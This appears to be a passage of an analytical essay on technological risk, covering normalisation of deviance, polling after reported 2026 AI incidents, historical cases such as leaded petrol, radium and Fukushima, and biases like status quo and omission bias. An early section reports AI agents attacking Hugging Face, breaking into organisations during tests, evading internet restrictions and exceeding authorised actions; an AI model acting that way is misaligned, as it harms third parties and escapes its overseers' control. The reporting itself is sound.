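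Organisations can make this mistake repeatedly. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to such a seal after a flight in 1981, and the design was not supposed to allow any. But the shuttle had come back safely, so they investigated, judged the damage tolerable and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they expanded what they considered tolerable.

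Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The managers followed the required procedures, and each decision departed only slightly from the last, but their standard for acceptable risk loosened with every safe return. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, because a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch. Many earlier flights had also lost foam but landed safely.

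Disasters make people more careful, but the effect fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years, although the risk of a flood had not fallen. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with flooded ones also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate. Seeing other people's floods on television seems to have some effect, which is relevant to AI because hardly anyone has experienced a serious AI incident directly.

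### The incidents and pauses of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that agents it had been testing were probably responsible. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

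OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It had also been holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A second round followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different discovery, that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. On 28 September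 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Other companies continued with releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new model on 30 September.

The July attack was an actual security breach for Hugging Face, and a near miss only in comparison with harm on a national or global scale. Reports of it could have had either of the effects that Tinsley and Dillon observed, since readers might notice that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack or that the attack had done no lasting damage.

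### Opinion before and after

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January in which 59% said AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. These differences probably reflect the pollsters' different samples and questions rather than a surge in concern in the spring and a fall after the incidents.

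Some pollsters have repeated the same question, or one very close to it:

| Question | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
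| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup (2026)) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | not yet repeated |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Roser, citing Pew) | 52% (June 2026) | not yet repeated |

Quinnipiac's polls come closest to a proper test, because the last two are only six months apart. The share expecting more harm than good did not rise between them. The large change came earlier. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the figure in March was 11 points higher than a year before. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March. If its September sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points between the two polls, so there might have been a small increase that they did not detect, but probably not a large one.

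The question is not ideal, however, because a person could read about the attack on Hugging Face, become much more worried about losing control of AI, and still expect AI to have the same effects on their own daily life. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is more relevant, but there is no March figure to compare with the 73%.

YouGov has asked about extinction for longer. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults told YouGov (2023) they were very concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 27% were somewhat concerned. By late 2024, the combined figure had fallen from 46% to 36% in the survey that MarketingProfs described. In March 2026, another YouGov survey found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't mention AI, so it doesn't show how concern about AI had changed since late 2024. The increase among liberals could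 have happened at almost any time in the three years before September 2026.

Conservatives did not become more concerned, which suggests that news of the incidents was not enough to change people's minds. If it had been, concern should have risen somewhat in both groups, unless conservatives heard less about the incidents or something else had already lowered their concern. Political loyalty may have affected how people responded to the news. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

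Publication dates can also be misleading. Pew published its 52% figure on 16 September, during the debate over the incidents, but had interviewed people on 22–28 June. Chapman University likewise published its fear survey in the autumn with answers from the spring.

Even a clear rise between June and September would not prove that the incidents caused it. The Public First poll came just after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and days after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. People may have been responding to those warnings more than to the attacks. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections, and jobs were a growing worry. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults were increasingly concerned about losing work to AI, and in May a majority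 of Americans already expected AI to take jobs (CBS News, 2026).

A better test would follow the same individuals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the previous round in February and March. The survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so it provides a good baseline. If the centre interviews these people again, it could compare those who had heard about the incidents with those who had not. This would show who had changed their mind, but it could not establish that the incidents were the cause, because people who follow AI news differ in other ways from people who don't.

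### Whether anyone acts differently

Americans became more worried about AI and used it more in the year before the incidents, according to the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These trends are consistent, since one person's boycott would hardly affect what companies build.

Many people also distinguish between using AI and depending on it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of people deliberately limited their use, mainly for privacy and security reasons. The university published the figure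 on 10 July, before the Hugging Face attack. A separate YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. If both figures are about right, many people in Britain have that concern but do not limit their use of AI.

Voters could act on their concern more effectively than consumers, by choosing candidates who would restrain AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But a voter can support something without letting it decide their vote, and Jain's 6% dates from before the incidents. If pollsters repeat that question, an increase in the share would be better evidence of a change in political behaviour than another rise in concern.

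The clearest changes in conduct came from the companies. OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell and gave up time in a race it says it is in, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. The link to the incidents is also much stronger than for public opinion, because OpenAI gave its agents' behaviour as the reason for the pause. Its motives are less clear, since fear of a catastrophe, lawsuits or regulation could each have led it to pause.

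Under the normalisation of deviance, a company would respond less to each new incident as it came to see agents exceeding their limits as an ordinary fault. OpenAI's response grew stronger at first. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks, and in September it announced a much broader pause with no fixed end. But those decisions were only about a month apart, whereas more than four years passed between the first damaged seal and the loss of *Challenger*.

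## Have societies erred more by fear or by haste with past technologies?

Societies have erred through both haste and fear. They burned leaded petrol for half a century after a government chemist warned that it could poison people, and in 1976 the United States vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Judging which mistake is more common would require a fair sample of past warnings. But the best-known collections of cases, from the European Environment Agency, consist almost entirely of dangers that societies failed to act on in time.

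The European Environment Agency's first collection, published in 2001, has 14 case studies. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. In many cases, many years passed between the warning and the regulators' action, according to the closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*. The second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), has 20 case studies, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (2013). Its table of contents lists nine on health hazards, six on ecosystems and five on newer technologies.

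### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the new fuel went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust from exhausts could endanger people on busy streets. Two years later, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning.

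General Motors and Standard Oil owned the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive that prevented engine knocking. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but no company could control it with a patent. Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers. After about seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer use and urged the government to keep studying the additive. Instead, the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

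Effective action began in the mid-1970s, about fifty years after Clark's warning, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that American car makers had started fitting to reduce smog. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. The total is uncertain because they took the link between blood lead and test scores from earlier studies and applied it to the whole population. But even on a narrower count of the harms, the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 1985 that removing most of the lead remaining in gasoline would bring benefits roughly ten times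 the cost.

### X-rays and radium

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and within months experimenters reported burns and hair loss. In 1901 William Rollins, a Boston dentist, showed that X-rays could kill guinea pigs and recommended shielding. Few people followed his advice. An international committee issued protection guidelines in 1928, but shoe shops kept buying X-ray machines that showed customers their feet inside new shoes. The United States had about 10,000 of these machines by the early 1950s, and Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957.

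Radium, discovered in 1898, also burned people who handled it. From 1917 the US Radium Corporation employed young women in New Jersey to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint, and taught them to shape their brushes with their lips, while the company's chemists worked behind lead screens. The first painters died in the early 1920s, and in 1925 the pathologist Harrison Martland showed that radium was the cause. Researchers later measured the radium in about 2,400 exposed people, many of them dial painters, and found 64 bone cancers, all among the 264 people with the highest doses.

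Other companies sold radium as medicine. A wealthy American, Eben Byers, drank about 1,400 bottles of a radium tonic and died in 1932. Only a few months earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered the manufacturer to stop advertising the tonic as harmless.

Banning X-rays in 1896 would have been a mistake too, because doctors were already using them to find bullets and broken bones. But screens and shorter exposures were inexpensive precautions, and shoe shops didn't need X-ray machines to fit shoes. Regulators could have prevented much of the harm without giving up the main benefit.

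### Nuclear power after Fukushima

The Fukushima nuclear disaster followed an unheeded warning. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the Japanese plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO asked for more studies and did not build a higher sea wall. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

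After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and power companies burned more fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died as a result. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers compared regions to estimate how much the increases reduced electricity use. They then estimated how many more people died in very cold weather because they had used less heating. For 21 large cities, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, compared with 1,232 deaths recorded as linked to the evacuation around the plant.

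That comparison attracted attention, but it does not show the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other reactors could not undo the accident, so the relevant comparison is with the future accidents the closures might have prevented. The Japanese government had also asked people to save electricity, so the effect of prices is harder to isolate. It could also have helped poorer households pay for heating. Neidell's team gave the 2021 journal version a more modest title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, which fits the evidence better.

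Germany had no accident of its own, yet it closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Higher prices also increased most electricity producers' profits at their customers' expense.

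More than 70% of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out came from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* gives the pollution cost as $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million per death. Air pollution mostly shortens the lives of people who are old or ill, so economists who value each year of life lost, rather than each death, would get a smaller figure. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, puts the total at €3–8 billion a year. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary from an environmental research group at the University of California, says the effects lasted through 2019 even after allowing for faster investment in renewable energy.

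These losses had causes besides fear of another Fukushima. Germany had agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and a later government had only recently extended the reactors' lives. Germany could also have closed coal plants first. The study therefore measures the losses from giving up nuclear power while coal plants could still replace it.

Even so, the reduction in accident risk was probably not worth the price. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €180 billion. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, the German closures would have had to reduce the annual chance of such an accident by about 1.7 percentage points. For ten reactors, that means one accident in every 600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two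 accidents on that scale, or about one in 7,000. Even if an accident cost four times as much, the break-even rate would be one in 2,400, about three times the historical rate.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the country's phase-out of nuclear power. Dread of nuclear power may explain part of this support, along with the difficulty of identifying anyone who died because a coal plant ran longer.

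### Counting the false alarms

When the agency was preparing the 2001 report, it asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner made a more thorough search for the 2013 report, described in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

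They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. For this evidence they used reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then national reviews, and then journal articles. Adding up the full list of cases in their chapter gives these totals:

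| Verdict | Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | People or the environment faced a real hazard | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
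| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | A regulator acted and the danger was not real | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected another severe outbreak of a crop disease. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in humans. The other two were the 1976 flu vaccinations and a long delay in approving radiation to kill bacteria in food.

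Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". But the cases are complaints about regulation, mostly from a handful of books, so they don't show how often regulators raise false alarms. The result mainly shows that critics often choose poor examples. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Among the cases with a clear verdict on the danger, 28 were real risks and four were not, so one in eight was a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all 32 undecided cases and half of those dangers proved unreal, there would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks, raising the share to nearly a third.

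Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to the standard of proof in an earlier version of the review. He argues that its criteria could classify nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a disputed statistical link as a proven cause. The later list still gives this complaint some support, because it counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider the flavouring safe in ordinary amounts. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by the overall result.

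Their treatment of nuclear power also leaves out deaths from the coal that reactors could have replaced, although they weigh accidents, waste and cost in deciding that critics had defined the risks too narrowly. They are right that fear was not the only reason American companies stopped building reactors. By late 1975, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

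### When a false alarm was a reasonable decision

A precaution can prove unnecessary and still have been a good decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, one of them fatally, with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following, and President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

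The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so spending $135 million on vaccinations was worthwhile if they had at least a 3.5% chance of preventing a similar pandemic. Lawsuits and other expenses later raised the total to roughly $225 million, which would require a chance of about 6%. Given what scientists knew at the time, the vaccinations were defensible at either cost.

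The government could still have reduced the harm. One scientific adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The official minutes record no real discussion of this, though some accounts say officials rejected it in private because distribution would take too long. Officials also kept to the plan after a British study in which the virus caused only minor symptoms in volunteers. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme.

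### What collections of disasters leave out

The agency chose its case studies on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its own scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy concerned with occupational and environmental health. It also looked for authors who had studied their subjects extensively. Their chapters were well informed, but people who spend years studying a hazard usually think it is important.

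A collection of known harms also leaves out warnings that people ignored with good results. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, partly because of doubts about its safety. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe continued with private money. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, and more than 10 million have been born since.

The benefits of a technology that goes unused are equally easy to miss. Hansen and Tickner report estimates for one case, food irradiation. American regulators approved no new uses between the late 1960s and early 1980s, although the Department of Agriculture later calculated that the benefits would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs. Treating 10% of poultry might have saved up to $50 million a year. Better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illness, so the size of the loss is unclear.

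A fairer method would start with warnings and then check which were right. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to do this with more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973. The researchers planned to judge each warning with at least two decades of hindsight and look for features that distinguished the true ones from the false ones. This method would still miss dangers that nobody warned about.

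The record therefore can't show whether false or missed alarms are more common, but it does show that missed alarms can last for decades when companies profit from a product and the victims are scattered or lack influence. False alarms can last too, since saccharin carried its warning for more than twenty years and Germany has not reopened its reactors. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can quickly correct overregulation, which was true of the flu vaccinations but not of these two cases.

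### The recombinant DNA pause

The microbiologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 did so before anyone had been harmed. The first warning came in 1971, when the cancer researcher Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. Three years later, he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments involving genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments involving DNA from animal viruses.

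About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they recommended sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later as evidence of safety accumulated.

Several things made agreement easier. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on the same public funders, who could withdraw their money. Scientists had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed anyone who broke the pause. The pause covered only certain experiments, and everyone expected a conference to review it within months. There was almost no commercial interest, since the first company to exploit the technique, Genentech, was founded in 1976. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics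 of altering human genes largely off the agenda, which left less to argue about.

Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the original request, later thought they had overreacted. No known epidemic has come from this research, so the strictest rules may have been a false alarm. If so, they did fairly little harm, since the pause lasted less than a year and insulin made by altered bacteria reached patients in 1982. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases do not include recombinant DNA research as a separate case, but they do include genetically modified organisms, classed as undecided.

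### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb at Berkeley considered whether it might destroy the world. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and concluded that the reaction would not spread.

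Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost by radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 report, compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen in the air would lose energy with the rate at which it would produce it. If the ratio of loss to production is above 1, the reaction dies out. The report deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than was thought likely, and still found a ratio of at least 1.6. The ratio fell that low only at temperatures no bomb then planned could reach, and the report identified another source of energy loss that would widen the margin. But it also described the argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and called for further work.

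Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that limit amounted to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe disputed Compton's account and said the calculations had shown the reaction was impossible, not merely improbable.

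But a calculation can be wrong. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that this one contained a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it did. The risk would have been 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Weapons physicists later made such an error. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

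The physicists had accepted some risk mainly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Almost nobody outside the project knew that the question had come up, and the people who would have died had no say in the decision.

### When a mistake would be final

With lead and radium, the harm eventually provided the evidence that led to controls. Martland could examine the bodies of dial painters, and doctors could measure lead in children's blood. These cases therefore show a good deal about how companies and regulators treat warnings, but very little about how likely they are to survive a technology that might allow only one mistake.

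Nor does it matter much, for such a technology, whether most past warnings were false. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *L* the loss from ignoring a true warning and *C* the cost of heeding a false one. If restraint would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If *L* is a thousand times *C*, restraint is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.1%, so even if 99 of every 100 past warnings were false, that would not justify ignoring the next one. The German phase-out is a reason to apply this rule carefully, because restraint can also kill people, which makes *C* larger.

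The atmosphere calculation is the only one of these cases in which people knowingly considered an outcome that would have left no chance to try again. Their survival is weak evidence that they chose an acceptable level of risk, since they would probably have survived even if they had been careless. The physicists could reduce the danger to a comparison between two rates and choose assumptions that exaggerated the risk, but nobody has found a similar calculation for powerful AI.

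## Is human irrationality a protection or a liability?

An error can be useful if it keeps people away from danger. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is inaccurate, but its owner may be safer than someone whose alarm sometimes stays silent in a fire. Similarly, people who resist a technology for bad reasons may escape a disaster that more careful reasoners would have risked.

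Several common habits might protect people in this way. They prefer what they already have, refuse to trade lives for money and distrust arguments they can't answer. They may also refuse to give way when doing so would benefit them. Any of these habits could stop a society from accepting Jones's gamble, in which faster growth justified a one-in-three chance of extinction. But people also fear vivid hazards more than large ones, soon forget their fear, and can be swayed by whoever frightens or reassures them best.

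### When a lean towards caution pays

The rule for heeding a single warning also applies to a general habit of rejecting new technologies. If *p* is the probability that a technology is disastrous, *M* the cost of a missed alarm and *F* the cost of a false one, the habit pays when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose the probability *p* that a new technology is harmful is 0.05, the loss *M* from accepting a harmful one is 100, and the loss *F* from rejecting a safe one is 2. The average loss is 5 for accepting everything and 1.9 for rejecting everything, so people who rejected new technologies out of superstition would do better than people who welcomed them all. But if the technology could have cured a common disease, *F* might be 10. The average loss from rejection would then be 9.5, and the superstition would do more harm than good. With these values of *p* and *M*, the two average losses are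 equal when *F* is about 5.3.

People can also try to tell the dangerous technologies from the safe ones. Suppose a safety test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. If *F* is 2, relying on the test gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 from the disasters it misses and 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 from its false alarms. The total is 1.19, compared with 1.9 for rejecting everything. But if the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the total rises to 10.19, because the test still misses one dangerous technology in five. Rejecting everything would then be the better policy, even though it ignores useful evidence.

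The formula assumes that erring towards caution leads to restraint. That depends on whether the error favours caution, whether the people who make it can stop the decision, and whether it lasts as long as the danger.

### Preferring things as they are

People tend to stay with whatever they have already chosen. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people chose an option more often when it was labelled as the current arrangement than when the same option had no label. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original scenarios with 627 Americans and found the effect in decisions about a budget, an investment and a job, but not in the choice of a car's colour.

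Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people favor the status quo. In the early 1990s, drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for cheaper insurance, but 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did. When a mining project forced a small German town to move, the government offered to pay for any of several new layouts. The residents chose one much like the old town, which had grown up haphazardly over centuries.

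Sticking with the status quo is often sensible, because changing takes effort and an arrangement that has worked so far will probably go on working. Xiao's team think these reasons are not enough to explain the bias, because it also appeared in scenarios where switching took no effort or money. People may give losses more weight than equal gains, or expect to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by making a change.

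This bias would slow the first adoption of AI, but it discourages caution once people depend on the technology. A company that has reorganised its work around an AI system will see withdrawing the system as the change. Marketers use free trials to make a product part of the status quo and therefore hard to give up, and AI companies offer free versions of their chatbots. Where companies can release AI systems without permission, a new restriction is also a change, and people who dislike change may oppose it.

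### Preferring to do nothing

A related error is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Most reluctant participants would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 9 in 10,000. Someone who refused a vaccine that killed 5 in 10,000 would double their child's risk of death to avoid causing the death themselves.

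Whether omission bias makes officials more careful therefore depends on what happens if they do nothing. If an AI system needs approval before release, the bias should make them more careful, because an official who approves a system that later causes a disaster has contributed to it by acting. If companies can release a system unless someone forbids it, the bias favours release, because an official who never proposed any controls has only failed to act.

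The size of omission bias is uncertain. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for moral judgements and blame than for decisions, so it may affect whom people blame after a disaster more than what they do beforehand. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* questions whether reluctance to vaccinate is evidence of this bias.

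### Refusing to put a price on lives

Many people think some things should never be exchanged for money. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred values" for values that a community treats as infinitely important, and "taboo trade-offs" for exchanges of those values for ordinary ones. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90% of people in his surveys opposed markets in human organs and adoption.

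Treating anything as infinitely important breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice, but it also saves effort. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that people who never drink don't have to ask whether they have had enough. Similarly, someone who considers human survival sacred will reject Jones's gamble without asking how fast the economy would grow.

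Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to a taboo trade-off. In one version of their story, a hospital director called Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, or on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Participants' average outrage at Robert, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on how long he thought about it as well as on what he did:

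| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the boy | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spent the money on other needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Even when Robert saved the boy, people thought worse of him for hesitating. Other participants read that he had one liver for two dying boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. They were less outraged when Robert took his time (3.2) than when he decided quickly (4.4).

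A politician who publicly asked how many deaths would be acceptable in return for faster growth could expect the same anger. That anger may prevent some reckless gambles, but it also discourages the calculations that would show which gambles are reckless. A hospital director who is afraid to compare the options won't find out whether $1 million worth of equipment might have saved more than one child.

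The taboo also depends on how the choice is described. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or tragic. A company that says its AI will make investors rich at some risk to the public is offering to trade lives for money, but if it says the AI will cure cancer, the trade is between some lives and others. The second description may be accurate, but it could weaken people's resistance even if it isn't.

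Not everyone shares the taboo. In another of Tetlock's experiments, students from campus political groups judged deals such as buying votes or paying someone to serve a prison sentence. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly bothered. The experiment included only 12 libertarians, and nobody seems to have run the test on people who lead AI companies. If those leaders think more like the libertarians, the taboo will be weakest among the people best placed to take the gamble.

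Dolan (2013) also argues, in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, that a taboo against a weapon may stop restraining individuals when it conflicts with another duty. His example is General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, who in 1945 suggested using gas against Japanese troops, hoping to save American lives. The United States never did so. A government that feared losing a war could likewise decide that its duty to protect its citizens outweighed its objection to a dangerous AI system.

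### The strength of being unable to yield

People asked to compromise a sacred value become less flexible negotiators and less sensitive to costs and benefits, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining that such inflexibility can be an advantage, because a person who visibly cannot give way may force the other side to do so. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it in practice during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and defence.

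Suppose a company would gain 100 by selling an AI system in a country. The government wants safety tests that would cost the company 30. The system is worth 50 to the government with the tests and 20 without them. The company threatens to leave unless the government drops the tests.

A government that is free to choose will give in, because 20 is better than nothing. But suppose that voters are so attached to the tests that the government would lose 40 in support by giving in. Giving in is now worth −20, so the government will refuse. If the company knows this, it will accept the tests, because a gain of 70 is better than nothing. The government ends up with 50 instead of 20 because its voters would have punished it for compromising.

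This works only if the company finds out in time. If its chief executive has already promised investors never to accept the tests, neither side can yield and there is no sale. Stubborn voters would then have kept out a system even though testing and selling it would have left both sides better off.

Reckless people can use the same tactic. A developer with so much debt that a pause would bankrupt it can tell a rival that it cannot stop. If the rival wants to avoid a race, it must wait instead. An inability to yield therefore strengthens reckless positions as well as cautious ones.

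A bargainer doesn't have to be irrational to benefit from having fewer choices. Schelling described people who deliberately give up some of their freedom because they calculate that this will help them. A perfectly rational government could get the same result by passing a law that allowed no exceptions to the tests.

### Distrust of clever arguments

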